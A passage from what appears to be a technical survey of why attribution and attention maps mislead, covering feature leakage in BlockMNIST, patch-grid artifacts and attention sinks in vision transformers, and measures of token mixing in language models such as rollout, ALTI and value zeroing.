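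The input $(1,0,1,1)$ has its digit on top. The gradient is $(1,-1,1,-1)$, as strong in the null block as in the digit. The weights on $x_3$ and $x_4$ come from the training images with a digit at the bottom. If every digit were on top, $f(x)=x_1-x_2$ would be enough, and the gradient in the bottom block would be zero. This smaller function outputs 0 for any digit at the bottom, so its accuracy on those images would be at chance, much like that of the networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top.

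Gradient times input removes the leakage if the null block is black. For the image $(1,0,0,0)$, it correctly returns $(1,0,0,0)$. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) states the general rule that the product shrinks to zero as the input does.

 

With the original null block of $(1,1)$, gradient times input returns $(1,0,1,-1)$. Each null pixel's score is as large in absolute value as that of the digit's stroke. The two null scores cancel, so the cell total for the null block is zero, as it should be, but a heatmap of absolute values would show a bright null block. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same result. With a baseline of two null blocks, $(1,1,1,1)$, it returns $(0,1,0,0)$, which removes the leakage, but this works only if the analyst knows what an empty region looks like.

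Occlusion results depend on how much is covered. Setting $x_3$ to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, and setting $x_4$ to zero raises it to 2, but setting both to zero leaves it unchanged. Similar cancellation could explain why removing the whole null block in BlockMNIST almost never changed a prediction, yet occlusion with squares 5 or 10 pixels wide highlighted that block. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass) also highlighted it. Some of that attribution may accurately reflect the effects of individual pixels that offset one another.

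### Why training pools the evidence

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can arise in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input has $d$ blocks. The signal, a fixed pattern multiplied by the label $y=\pm1$, appears in one block chosen at random from the first half. Every block also has a little noise. In the simplest case, with $d=10$, one number per block and no noise, an input has a 1 or −1 in one of its first five positions and zeros everywhere else.

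The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, in the limit of infinite width, with both layers trained by gradient descent. It relies on an earlier result by Chizat and Bach that if this training converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, whose lowest score for the correct class is as high as possible given a limit on the size of the weights.

The next step is to find such a classifier. In the simplest case, the one in the paper is proportional to

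$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1+s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s),\qquad s=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

The network adds up all five positions because the same neurons can then detect the signal wherever it is. Separate neurons for each position would have to share the limited weights. With $d=10$, adding the positions gives a margin of 0.204, while the best margin with separate neurons is 0.071.

Since $f$ depends on the input only through the sum $s$, the gradient is equally large at all five positions, including the four empty ones. It is zero at the other five, where no example had a signal. The full theorem gives the same result for larger blocks if the noise level is below $1/(10d)$.

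The theorem shows that one max-margin classifier has this property, not that training must produce it. But when the researchers trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on the ten-number inputs, its gradients were equal across the five positions, even though such a network's gradients could have marked only the signal. A linear model's gradients could not have done so, because they are the same for every input.

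*Feature Averaging* (2024) reports similar pooling without assuming infinite width. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that when data form several well-separated clusters, gradient descent makes each hidden neuron's weights approximate an average of the cluster centres. Networks trained to predict the cluster instead of the class learned separate features. The proof assumes that only the first layer is trained, and the study concerns robustness to attack, not attribution. But this kind of averaging causes the leakage in Shah and colleagues' theorem.

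### Sensitivity and contribution

These gradients are arguably correct, because a gradient measures sensitivity to change and drawing a stroke in the null block would change the score. Feature leakage also does not violate the Dummy axiom, since the network's output depends on both blocks. Grad-CAM's heat on the unseen band of the masked VGG16 is a different kind of error, because that band could not affect the output.

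Shah and colleagues accept that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but they point out that people use attribution maps to find the parts of an image that led to the prediction. Someone who sees a bright null block will probably conclude that its pattern of lines was important evidence.

Nor is the gradient a reliable guide to what would change the output, except for tiny changes. Consider a second function for the five-position data:

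$$g(x)=2\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-\tfrac12)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i-\tfrac12)\big]$$

The function $g$ gives the same scores as the plain sum $x_1+\dots+x_5$ on every training input. At $(1,0,0,0,0)$, the sum has a gradient of 1 in all five positions, while $g$ has a gradient of 2 in the first and 0 in the rest. A full-sized signal in an empty position still affects both functions equally. For example, changing the second position to −1 lowers both scores from 1 to 0. The gradient of $g$ does not reflect this effect because it is 0 in the empty positions.

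A region can also influence a prediction without containing any information about the class. For instance, a network might subtract the background's brightness from the object's. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) call such inputs suppressor variables and propose a way to reduce their attribution. Unlike a leaked feature, a suppressor contributes to the output for the image being explained.

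### Leakage or visual salience?

The null block contains sharp lines, so attribution methods might highlight it simply because it stands out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it was on half of each, and a third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set used the watermark, and their performance fell when it no longer indicated the class.

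All five attribution methods in the study highlighted the watermark however the network had been trained, even if it had never seen one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the share of attribution that the watermark's area received, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%.

Salience cannot explain the BlockMNIST-Top result, because the null block has the same lines there but the gradient no longer highlights it. The watermark study did not include plain gradients, and several of the methods it tested multiply by the input, which favours bright pixels. Feature leakage may explain the results for some methods and salience for others. Layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted the null block in a ResNet18 trained on BlockMNIST-Top, which fits salience better than feature leakage.

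Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, treat leakage as a fault in the network, which they say relies on the null block. They edited the network's weights so that an image with a null block produced the same internal activations as a cleaned version. Editing with one cleaned image lowered their leakage score for Integrated Gradients from 3.597 to 2.417 and barely changed accuracy (99.17% to 99.03%). This suggests part of the attribution reflected a real response to the lines in the null block. But about two thirds of the score remained, and editing a network to ignore the lines does not necessarily make it insensitive to a digit in the same place.

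### Robust training as a remedy

The five-position example shows why adversarial training might prevent leakage. Suppose an attacker can change every position by up to 0.35, the budget that Shah and colleagues used on these data. The attacker can lower the plain sum by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which turns a correct 1 into −0.75. The same attack leaves 0.65 in the signal position and −0.35 in the others. Only the signal is beyond $g$'s threshold of one half, so $g$ is still positive, at 0.3. In the experiment, the adversarially trained network's gradient marked only the signal. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that adversarial training leads to separate detectors with thresholds.

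Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, provide a more general theory for networks with one hidden layer. They analyse a training objective closely related to adversarial training, in which each pixel can change by a limited amount. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks, the solutions approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among such classifiers, minimises

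$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,\big(\mu_0(x)+\mu_1(x)\big)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The first term is the sum of the absolute gradient values, averaged over the data from both classes ($\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$). The second, weighted by $\alpha$, measures the function's complexity. Penalising a sum of absolute values tends to push many of them to zero. At a training input in the five-position example, the sum is 5 for the pooled function and 2 for $g$. The theory explains why the maps become sparse but does not guarantee that the remaining attribution is in the right place.

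Results on photographs are less encouraging than those on BlockMNIST. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses ROAD, a removal test without retraining in which higher scores are better. Adversarial training changed the plain gradient's score from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.13 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Integrated Gradients improved more, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. However, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNette images from 96.3% to 70.8%.

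Adversarial training improved people's ratings of the maps more than it improved results on the removal test. In the same study, 65 graduate students rated whether plain gradient maps gave enough information to understand the network's decision, and the average rating rose from 2.08 to 2.99 out of 5 with adversarial training. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found a similar gap for networks made robust in other ways, such as training on noisy images. Maps from these networks looked more plausible but were not generally more faithful.

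## Patch grids and token mixing in vision transformers

A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches, which leaves the patch grid visible in a gradient map of the pixels. Assigning one attribution score to each patch hides the grid but assumes that each token still describes the patch it started from, which may not be true after several attention layers.

### The gradient inside a patch

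Write $x_t$ for the pixel values of patch $t$ as one long vector. For a colour patch 16 pixels wide, it has 16×16×3 = 768 entries. A learned matrix $E$ turns the patch into a token, as *Subtoken Vision Transformer for Fine-grained Recognition* (2026) sets out in slightly different notation:

$$z_t = E\,x_t + p_t$$

The vector $p_t$, called the position embedding, tells the network where the patch was. Since patches do not overlap, the pixels of patch $t$ can influence the class score only through $z_t$. If $g_t$ is the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to $z_t$, the chain rule gives

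$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_t}=E^{\top}g_t=\sum_d g_{t,d}\,e_d$$

Here $e_d$ is row $d$ of the matrix, a filter the size of one patch. Every patch uses the same filters, so the gradient in each patch is a weighted sum of them, and only the weights $g_{t,d}$ differ between patches.

For example, a row of pixels could be split into patches four pixels wide and embedded with two filters, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 3). If two neighbouring tokens both have the gradient (2, 1), the pixel gradient along the row is 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5. It drops from 5 to 2 at the patch edge even if the image is uniform there. If the second token instead had the gradient (5, −1), the pixel gradient would be 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, with no jump, but the formula does not require neighbouring tokens to match in this way.

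Dividing an image into 16×16 patches creates the same stride problem as in convolutional networks, with a stride of 16. Kinoshita and Kiya's condition for an even gradient, extended to that stride, requires a filter to contain a 16×16 block of equal weights. A 16×16 filter can meet this condition only if all its weights are equal, and a network with only such filters would receive only the average colour of each patch.

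The grid does not affect the patch totals of gradient times input. Summing the pixel scores in a patch gives $x_t^{\top}E^{\top}g_t = g_t\cdot(E\,x_t)$, which is the score of the token's image content. A user who needs only one number per patch can therefore use this sum and avoid the grid.

### Tokens that stop describing their patches

An attention layer adds a weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$ to the token at position $i$, where the value vector $v_j$ comes from token $j$ and the weights $A_{ij}$ add up to 1. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that this is a sum of local data only if each incoming token comes from a single patch. That condition already fails at the second attention layer.

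An influential token in the last layer therefore need not identify the image region responsible, as *SAP-ViT* (2026) notes. Its classifier adds up evidence patch by patch, but the method must still trace that evidence back to the input, and the paper presents the result only as an approximation. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that each token's position matches its image region. It arranges a transformer's last-layer tokens in a 14×14 grid and enlarges the grid with bilinear interpolation. The method certifies that a pixel's rank is stable under small changes to the image, but that rank may still be assigned to the wrong pixel.

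In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found an extreme case of mixing in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In the largest model, 2.37% of patch tokens had a norm (vector length) above 150, while most stayed below 100. These high-norm tokens appeared mainly on patches that resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training.

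To see what the tokens contained, the researchers trained simple linear models to make predictions from one token at a time.

| Prediction from a single token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Its position in the image | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses tokens from redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A token that began as a patch of sky could therefore help identify an aircraft elsewhere in the image while holding little information about its own location. An attribution map that gives this token a high score may be correct about the token's importance but misleading about the importance of the sky.

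In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) give causal evidence that high-norm tokens largely lose the content of their own patches. They traced the high norms in OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. By editing such neurons, they could make high-norm tokens appear wherever they chose. They applied this method to photographs with a misleading word written over the object, which fooled the related model CLIP 50.5% of the time. Moving the high norms onto the patches with the writing cut this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the writing (7.6%). Attribution on pixels under a high-norm token may therefore be leakage in the strict sense. Natural high-norm tokens mostly sit on plain background, though, so they usually have less local content to lose.

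### Registers and attention sinks

High-norm tokens are most conspicuous in attention maps. These maps usually show how much weight the class token, an extra token used to make the prediction, gives each patch in the last layer. Darcet and colleagues retrained the models with additional tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and a single register was enough to remove the visible artifacts. On one benchmark, an object-discovery method that relies on smooth features found the right object in 35.3% of images with the original DINOv2 and 55.4% with registers. With OpenCLIP, registers lowered the figure slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

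Jiang and colleagues achieved a similar effect without retraining by moving the high norms into an added blank token. Deleting them instead reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs whatever these tokens store. The researchers also compared the attention maps with hand-drawn object outlines. Adding the token raised the overlap from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP, but only from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. The DINOv2 version trained with registers scored only 33.9%, even though its maps look cleaner.

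Registers do not make attention maps reliable in large models. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, split what the class token receives in the last layer into two sums:

$$o_{\text{class}}=\sum_{i\in\text{patches}}a_i v_i+\sum_{j\in\text{registers}}a_j v_j$$

An attention map shows only the attention weights on the patches. If the registers receive 90% of the attention, the map shows how the remaining 10% is divided among the patches, and rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 hides how small that share is. Lappe and Giese blocked attention to one group of tokens at a time and compared the outputs across many images. In the two smaller DINOv2 models, the patches alone reproduced the structure of the full output almost perfectly. In the two larger models they did not, and in the largest, the registers alone came closer than the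 patches did. For one image, the output from the patches was nearly orthogonal to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.009.

The largest model had the same problem without registers, because its class token had almost reached its final state before the last layer. The residual connection carried that state forward, and the last layer's attention made only small corrections. An attention map of that layer therefore shows where those corrections came from rather than where the prediction came from.

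High norm and high attention also do not always coincide. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments and found patches in a mid-sized DINOv2 model that dominated the attention map but had ordinary norms. They also found high-norm tokens in small models, including a small OpenCLIP. The pattern did not hold in hierarchical transformers, the kind in which Nishankar and colleagues found a final 7×7 grid. In Swin-S, high-norm tokens were better than ordinary ones for reconstructing their own patches, and in PVT-b2, their positions could be recovered from them perfectly.

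A position that draws a large share of attention from many others is an attention sink. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that sinks can do two different jobs. Since the attention weights must add up to 1, a part of the network that has nothing to contribute can direct its attention to a token whose value is close to zero. They call this a no-op. In a broadcast, the sink has a value of normal size and adds the same information to many positions. For a no-op, suppose a share of at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention goes to the sink $s$, and the output has length at most $\delta$. Then

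$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With 90% of the attention on the sink and no output at all, the sink's value can be at most a ninth as long as the longest one.

No-ops and broadcasts both occur in DINOv2, and both make the attention map misleading. A no-op highlights a patch that contributed almost nothing, while a broadcast can highlight a background patch whose token carries information from elsewhere. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector would remove the highlights caused by no-ops but not those caused by broadcasts. Fesser and colleagues found that registers take over both functions rather than eliminating them.

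Sinks also affect models that combine images with text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in several such models, removing a visual sink shifts its attention to a sink in the text rather than to the relevant object. This changes the attention map but hardly changes the answers. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes a robot controller, 12 grid cells received 31.9% of all image attention regardless of what the cameras showed. After the team added registers and artificial sinks, the attention followed the bag of popcorn that the robot was reaching for. The published before-and-after maps come from different tasks, so they illustrate the change but are not a controlled test. The team also tracked how much attention each group of tokens received, which readers need to know to judge whether a clean map matters.

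### AttnLRP and LeGrad

Attention weights alone do not measure contribution, so newer methods also use the class score. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to attention layers. Its rules pass relevance backwards through both the values and the softmax, the function that produces the attention weights. The method can therefore trace information in a late-layer token back to its source patches, which directly addresses token mixing.

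Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, instead ask how the class score would respond if the network paid more attention to a given position. At each layer, they average the tokens, apply the classifier to the average to get a score $s$, and take the gradient of $s$ with respect to the attention weights. They discard negative gradients, average over all the attending positions, and then average over layers. The chain rule shows what this measures. If $o_i$ is the attention output at position $i$,

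$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}}=v_j\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial o_i}$$

LeGrad gives a no-op sink almost no score because the sink's value vector is near zero. A broadcast sink that holds evidence for the class can still score highly, and that score appears at the sink's own patch in the map. Averaging over layers may partly correct this, because tokens have mixed less in the early layers.

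On a small OpenCLIP model, LeGrad's maps overlapped with object outlines by 58.7%, compared with 43.8% for raw attention and 40.6% for attention rollout, which combines attention across layers. Its advantage was smaller in tests that remove parts of the image, where it performed about as well as TextSpan, which scored only 40.3% on the outlines.

### How DAVE removes the grid

*DAVE*, which Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues published in February 2026, tries to produce a usable map at the level of pixels. It starts by writing each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input, plus a constant:

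$$F(X)=L(X)\,X+B$$

In an attention layer, for example, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights. By the product rule, a small change $H$ in the input changes the output by

$$L(X)\,H+\big(DL(X)[H]\big)\,X$$

The first term, the effective transformation, is what the layer does to its input with the matrix held fixed. The second term, the operator variation, comes from changes in the matrix itself. DAVE keeps only the effective transformation.

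An example with a single input shows why this might help. The Swish activation function is $x\,\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $x=-2$, the effective weight is $\varphi(-2)=0.12$, and multiplying it by the input gives −0.24, exactly the function's value. The full gradient there is −0.09, so gradient times input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign.

If the operator variation is dropped, however, a patch that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere will be missing from the map. Suppose the output is $a(x_1)\,x_2$, where $x_1$ determines how much attention $x_2$ receives. With $a$ held fixed, $x_2$ gets all the credit and $x_1$ gets none, although changing $x_1$ would change the output. *HiLRP* (2026), a newer set of relevance-propagation rules, also holds the attention weights fixed, so it omits such patches too. AttnLRP can give them credit because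 it passes relevance through the softmax.

The effective transformation still ends with the matrix $E$, so the patch grid remains. DAVE's next step moves the image slightly, computes the transformation, moves the result back and averages over many such movements $\tau$:

$$W^{\text{eq}}(X)=\int \big[\tau^{-1}\circ W\circ\tau\big](X)\,d\nu(\tau)$$

Here $W$ is the effective transformation of the whole network and $\nu$ is the distribution of movements. Wróbel and colleagues use rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 10% of the image in each direction, and a left-right flip half the time. A 10% shift is 22 pixels, more than the width of a patch, so across the movements each pixel occupies every position in the patch. In the four-pixel example, averaging 2, 3, 4, 5 over all four offsets gives 3.5 at every pixel.

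DAVE also adds random noise to each image before computing the transformation. For ordinary transformers, the noisy image is

$$x_\theta=(1-\theta)\,x+\sqrt{1-(1-\theta)^2}\;\varepsilon$$

with $\theta$ drawn between 0 and 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ standard Gaussian noise. At the upper end, the picture is at half strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, so some of the averaged inputs look very different from the original photograph.

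The last step multiplies the averaged transformation by the original image, pixel by pixel, so some of the fine detail in the finished map can come from the image itself. Even a perfectly smooth transformation would produce a map that shows the image's edges. The averaging also breaks completeness, because transformations computed for other images need not add up to the score for this one.

### What the scores show

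Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on four transformers. In the table, the first number in each cell is the score on GridPG, the test with a grid of four photographs. The second is the EnergyPG score, the share of positive attribution inside the object's bounding box. Chefer-LRP is an earlier version of relevance propagation for transformers.

| GridPG / EnergyPG (%) | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO-B |
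|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.67 / 55.33 | 30.25 / 62.72 | 30.01 / 67.32 | 33.28 / 69.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 / 56.02 | 30.18 / 60.78 | 31.48 / 68.10 | 33.13 / 70.93 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 / 80.06 | 42.58 / 77.83 | 34.62 / 77.54 | 28.96 / 82.26 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 / 60.75 | 54.63 / 68.16 | 53.84 / 77.65 | 37.49 / 75.98 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 / 80.82 | 55.47 / 79.62 | 52.27 / 81.94 | 49.99 / 81.56 |
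| DAVE | 60.19 / 78.60 | 63.52 / 82.23 | 65.76 / 82.43 | 51.33 / 83.38 |

DAVE has the best GridPG score on every model. Its largest lead is on DeiT-III-B, where it beats AttnLRP by 11.92 points. Its leads on EnergyPG are small, and on ViT-B it trails Chefer-LRP by 2.22 points.

LeGrad and AttnLRP swap ranks between the two tests. On DINO-B, LeGrad puts 82% of its attribution inside the object's box, but on the test of picking one photograph out of four it scores little better than the 25% expected from a uniform map. It probably highlights any object present, regardless of class. One possible reason is that LeGrad applies the classifier to averaged tokens from every layer, although DINO-B's classifier was trained only on the final class token.

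The comparison with DAVE put LeGrad and Chefer-LRP at a disadvantage. Both methods produce one score per patch, and the researchers enlarged their maps with bilinear interpolation, which moves attribution across the borders between photographs. If each photograph is seven patches wide and the correct one holds half the attribution, evenly spread, this should lower the score by only about one percentage point. That is close to DAVE's lead over Chefer-LRP on DINO-B but far too little to explain its lead on DeiT-III-B.

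The paper gives no scores for DAVE's separate steps on these four models. SmoothGrad's low scores show that adding noise to a plain gradient is not enough. B-cos transformers, whose built-in explanation is essentially the effective transformation multiplied by the input, also provide indirect evidence about what each step contributes. On one of these, GridPG rose from 55.71% for gradient times input to 79.67% for the built-in explanation and 84.00% for DAVE. Most of that gain came from dropping the operator variation, and the averaging added about four points. On a version that starts with several convolutional layers instead of a single patch embedding, the averaging added less than one point. This fits the idea that the averaging mainly corrects artifacts from the patch grid, although B-cos networks may not represent ordinary transformers.

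### Artifact or dependence on position?

The patch grid, like the stride grid in convolutional networks, reflects the model's real dependence on its input pixels for any one image, but it does not help show which part of the object mattered. In the four-pixel example, a small increase in the last pixel of a patch raises the score 2.5 times as much as the same increase in the first. The averaged map gives both pixels 3.5, which is correct only as an average over possible alignments.

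Wróbel and colleagues chose their range of rotations because predictions changed relatively little within it, but they report no similar check for shifts or flips. They also show that DAVE's maps stay consistent when the image is rotated by 5° and shifted by 20 pixels. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy because the method averages over such rotations and shifts.

Flips are harder to justify than small shifts. A flipped chest scan has the heart on the wrong side, and flipped text is unreadable, so the average includes explanations of images that the network may treat differently from the original. *Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation* (Docherty, Vamvakeros and Cooper, 2024) uses flips to average out positional information, which is a nuisance in its work on microscope images.

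Position on the larger grid may matter too. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier relevance-propagation methods wrongly ignore the position embeddings. On DeiT models, maps made only from the relevance of these embeddings did about as well as AttnLRP's. But this does not show that the networks relied heavily on position. For gradient times input, a token's score splits into

$$g_t\cdot z_t=g_t\cdot(E\,x_t)+g_t\cdot p_t$$

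and both parts contain the same token gradient $g_t$. If the gradient is large on the object, the position part will tend to outline the object even if its exact location was unimportant. Relevance propagation uses different rules, but a similar overlap could explain the result.

### Smaller and overlapping patches

Using smaller patches is an alternative to repairing the map. Reducing the patch width from 16 to 8 pixels increases the number of tokens for a 224×224 image from 196 to 784. Because every token attends to every other, the attention computation grows about sixteenfold, and the network must be retrained for the smaller patches.

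An existing network can use overlapping patches. With a patch width of 16 and a stride of 8, there are 27×27 = 729 tokens, and most pixels belong to four patches. The gradient at each of these pixels is the sum of four contributions, which softens the grid. In the one-row example, halving the stride turns 2, 3, 4, 5 into 6, 8, 6, 8, which reduces the ratio of the largest value to the smallest from 2.5 to 1.33. A stride of 4 gives 2,809 tokens and needs about 200 times the original attention computation. Docherty and colleagues warn that overlapping patches can blur the features, and that strides of 1 or 2 can cause numerical errors. The network also processes more tokens than it did in training, so the map explains a slightly different model.

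Docherty and colleagues combine a stride of 4 with an approach similar to DAVE's. They shift the image by a few pixels, compute the features, enlarge them, shift them back and average the results. Each shift puts the patch boundaries in new places on the image, so the average contains information that interpolating a single grid could not provide. With a stride of 4, shifts of more than two pixels added little.

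*Subtoken Vision Transformer for Fine-grained Recognition* saves computation by splitting only the most important patches into smaller ones. It chooses them by the class token's attention, so it could split the wrong patches if there is an attention sink on a plain background. Tokens still mix information with each other when the patches are smaller.

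## How far information spreads between token positions in language models

Attribution maps for language models can also assign scores to the wrong word, but only when the scores are computed inside the network. A score computed at an input embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer, belongs only to that token. Hidden layers mix information between tokens, so a score computed there can attribute evidence from "keys" to the later word "cabinet". In models where each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, evidence from a later word is never attributed to an earlier one.

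### Three tokens, two layers

Suppose a layer's attention weights for three tokens are the rows of $A$. Giving the attention and the residual connection equal weight means averaging $A$ with the identity matrix $I$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.4&0.3&0.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac12A+\tfrac12I=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\\0.2&0.15&0.65\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the averaged matrix by itself gives the result for two such layers. The last row of the product is (0.3675, 0.21, 0.4225), so the last position is 37% the first token, 21% the second and 42% its own.

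Suppose the tokens carry evidence of 5, 0 and 1 for some output, and the model reads the output from the last position. The score is 0.3675 × 5 + 0.4225 × 1 = 2.26. A map computed at that hidden position puts all 2.26 on the third word. Gradient times input, computed at the embeddings, correctly gives 1.84 to the first word, 0 to the second and 0.42 to the third. The mixing shares alone would wrongly assign 21% of the score to the second word, which carried no evidence.

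### How much of its own token a position keeps

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured mixing in BERT, a language model in which each position can attend to words on both sides. Their method, hidden token attribution, takes the gradient of a hidden vector instead of the gradient of the output. For the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, the share of input token $x_i$ is

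$$c^l_{ij}=\frac{\lVert\partial e^l_j/\partial x_i\rVert_2}{\sum_k\lVert\partial e^l_j/\partial x_k\rVert_2}$$

A position's own token contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. The test inputs averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would be 1.7% each. A position's own token was usually still the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions. Most of the context came from nearby words, although distant words contributed more in the deeper layers than in the earlier ones.

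Despite this mixing, the original tokens remained easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden vectors back to input embeddings, then picked the closest token in the same input. The pick was correct for 93% of positions in the last layer. This is compatible with the gradient shares because a small part of a vector can be enough to identify a token, especially among a few dozen candidates. The gradient shares also measure sensitivity to tiny changes, not the amount of stored content.

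### Attention to mixtures

An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel with separate weights. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) used hidden token attribution to trace each head's output to the layer just below and to the input words. The attributions to the layer below closely matched the attention weights, with a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. For attributions to the input words, the correlation was under 0.5 in most heads after four layers, and the median in the last four layers was below 0.25.

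An attention map from a late layer therefore accurately shows which positions a head reads, but it doesn't reliably show which words the information came from. BERT's early layers mostly attend to preceding words and its later layers to following words. But the information in the later layers comes fairly evenly from input words on both sides, because the positions they attend to already contain information from preceding words.

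Different attention weights can also produce the same output. If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give 2. Brunner and colleagues prove that such alternative weights generally exist when the text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions (64 in BERT). When they removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, BERT's middle layers no longer showed a peak of attention on separator tokens.

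Pascual and colleagues instead interpret these separators as places where the model stores general context. Hidden token attribution cannot show which interpretation is correct, because its shares always add up to 1. A separator may contain information from many words and still add almost nothing to the positions that attend to it.

### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which extends the three-token calculation to any number of layers. It averages the weights over heads, mixes in the identity matrix and multiplies the results:

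$$R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)},\qquad \hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12A^{(l)}+\tfrac12I$$

They tested rollout on a six-layer model trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared its scores with those from blank-out, a form of occlusion that replaces one token at a time with an "unknown word" marker and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The rank correlation with the blank-out scores was 0.71 for rollout, 0.69 for raw attention in the first layer, and 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer. The first-layer result fits the mixing explanation, since only the first layer attends to tokens that have not yet mixed.

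That model let every position attend in both directions. Most current language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour the first tokens in these models. In the three-token example, after 12 identical layers, rollout would attribute 96% of the last position to the first token and less than 1% to its own token, whatever the words were.

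### ALTI and value zeroing

Rollout also ignores the length of the vectors that the attention weights multiply, so it attributes influence to no-op sinks. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) instead measures the length of the vector that each token contributes, after the residual connection and layer normalization (which rescales each vector to a standard size). By this measure, the residual connection and normalization cancel much of the mixing. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the residual connection carries forward a vector that is already a mixture from earlier layers, so a low mixing ratio in one layer does not mean that the position still represents its own word.

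ALTI, from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, uses direction as well as length. It writes the output of an attention block at position $i$ as a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one from each token, plus a constant. A token's contribution is larger if its vector lies closer to the output $y_i$:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\;\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

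For example, if three tokens contribute (4, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5), the output is (4, 0). ALTI attributes all of it to the first token, whereas attribution by vector length would give that token the smallest share. ALTI's attribution describes the sum well, but removing either of the other two tokens would change the output greatly.

Value zeroing, the method proposed in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, makes that removal directly. It sets token $j$'s value vector to zero in one layer, leaves the attention weights alone and measures how far the layer's output at position $i$ moves:

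$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\big(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\,\tilde x_i\big)$$
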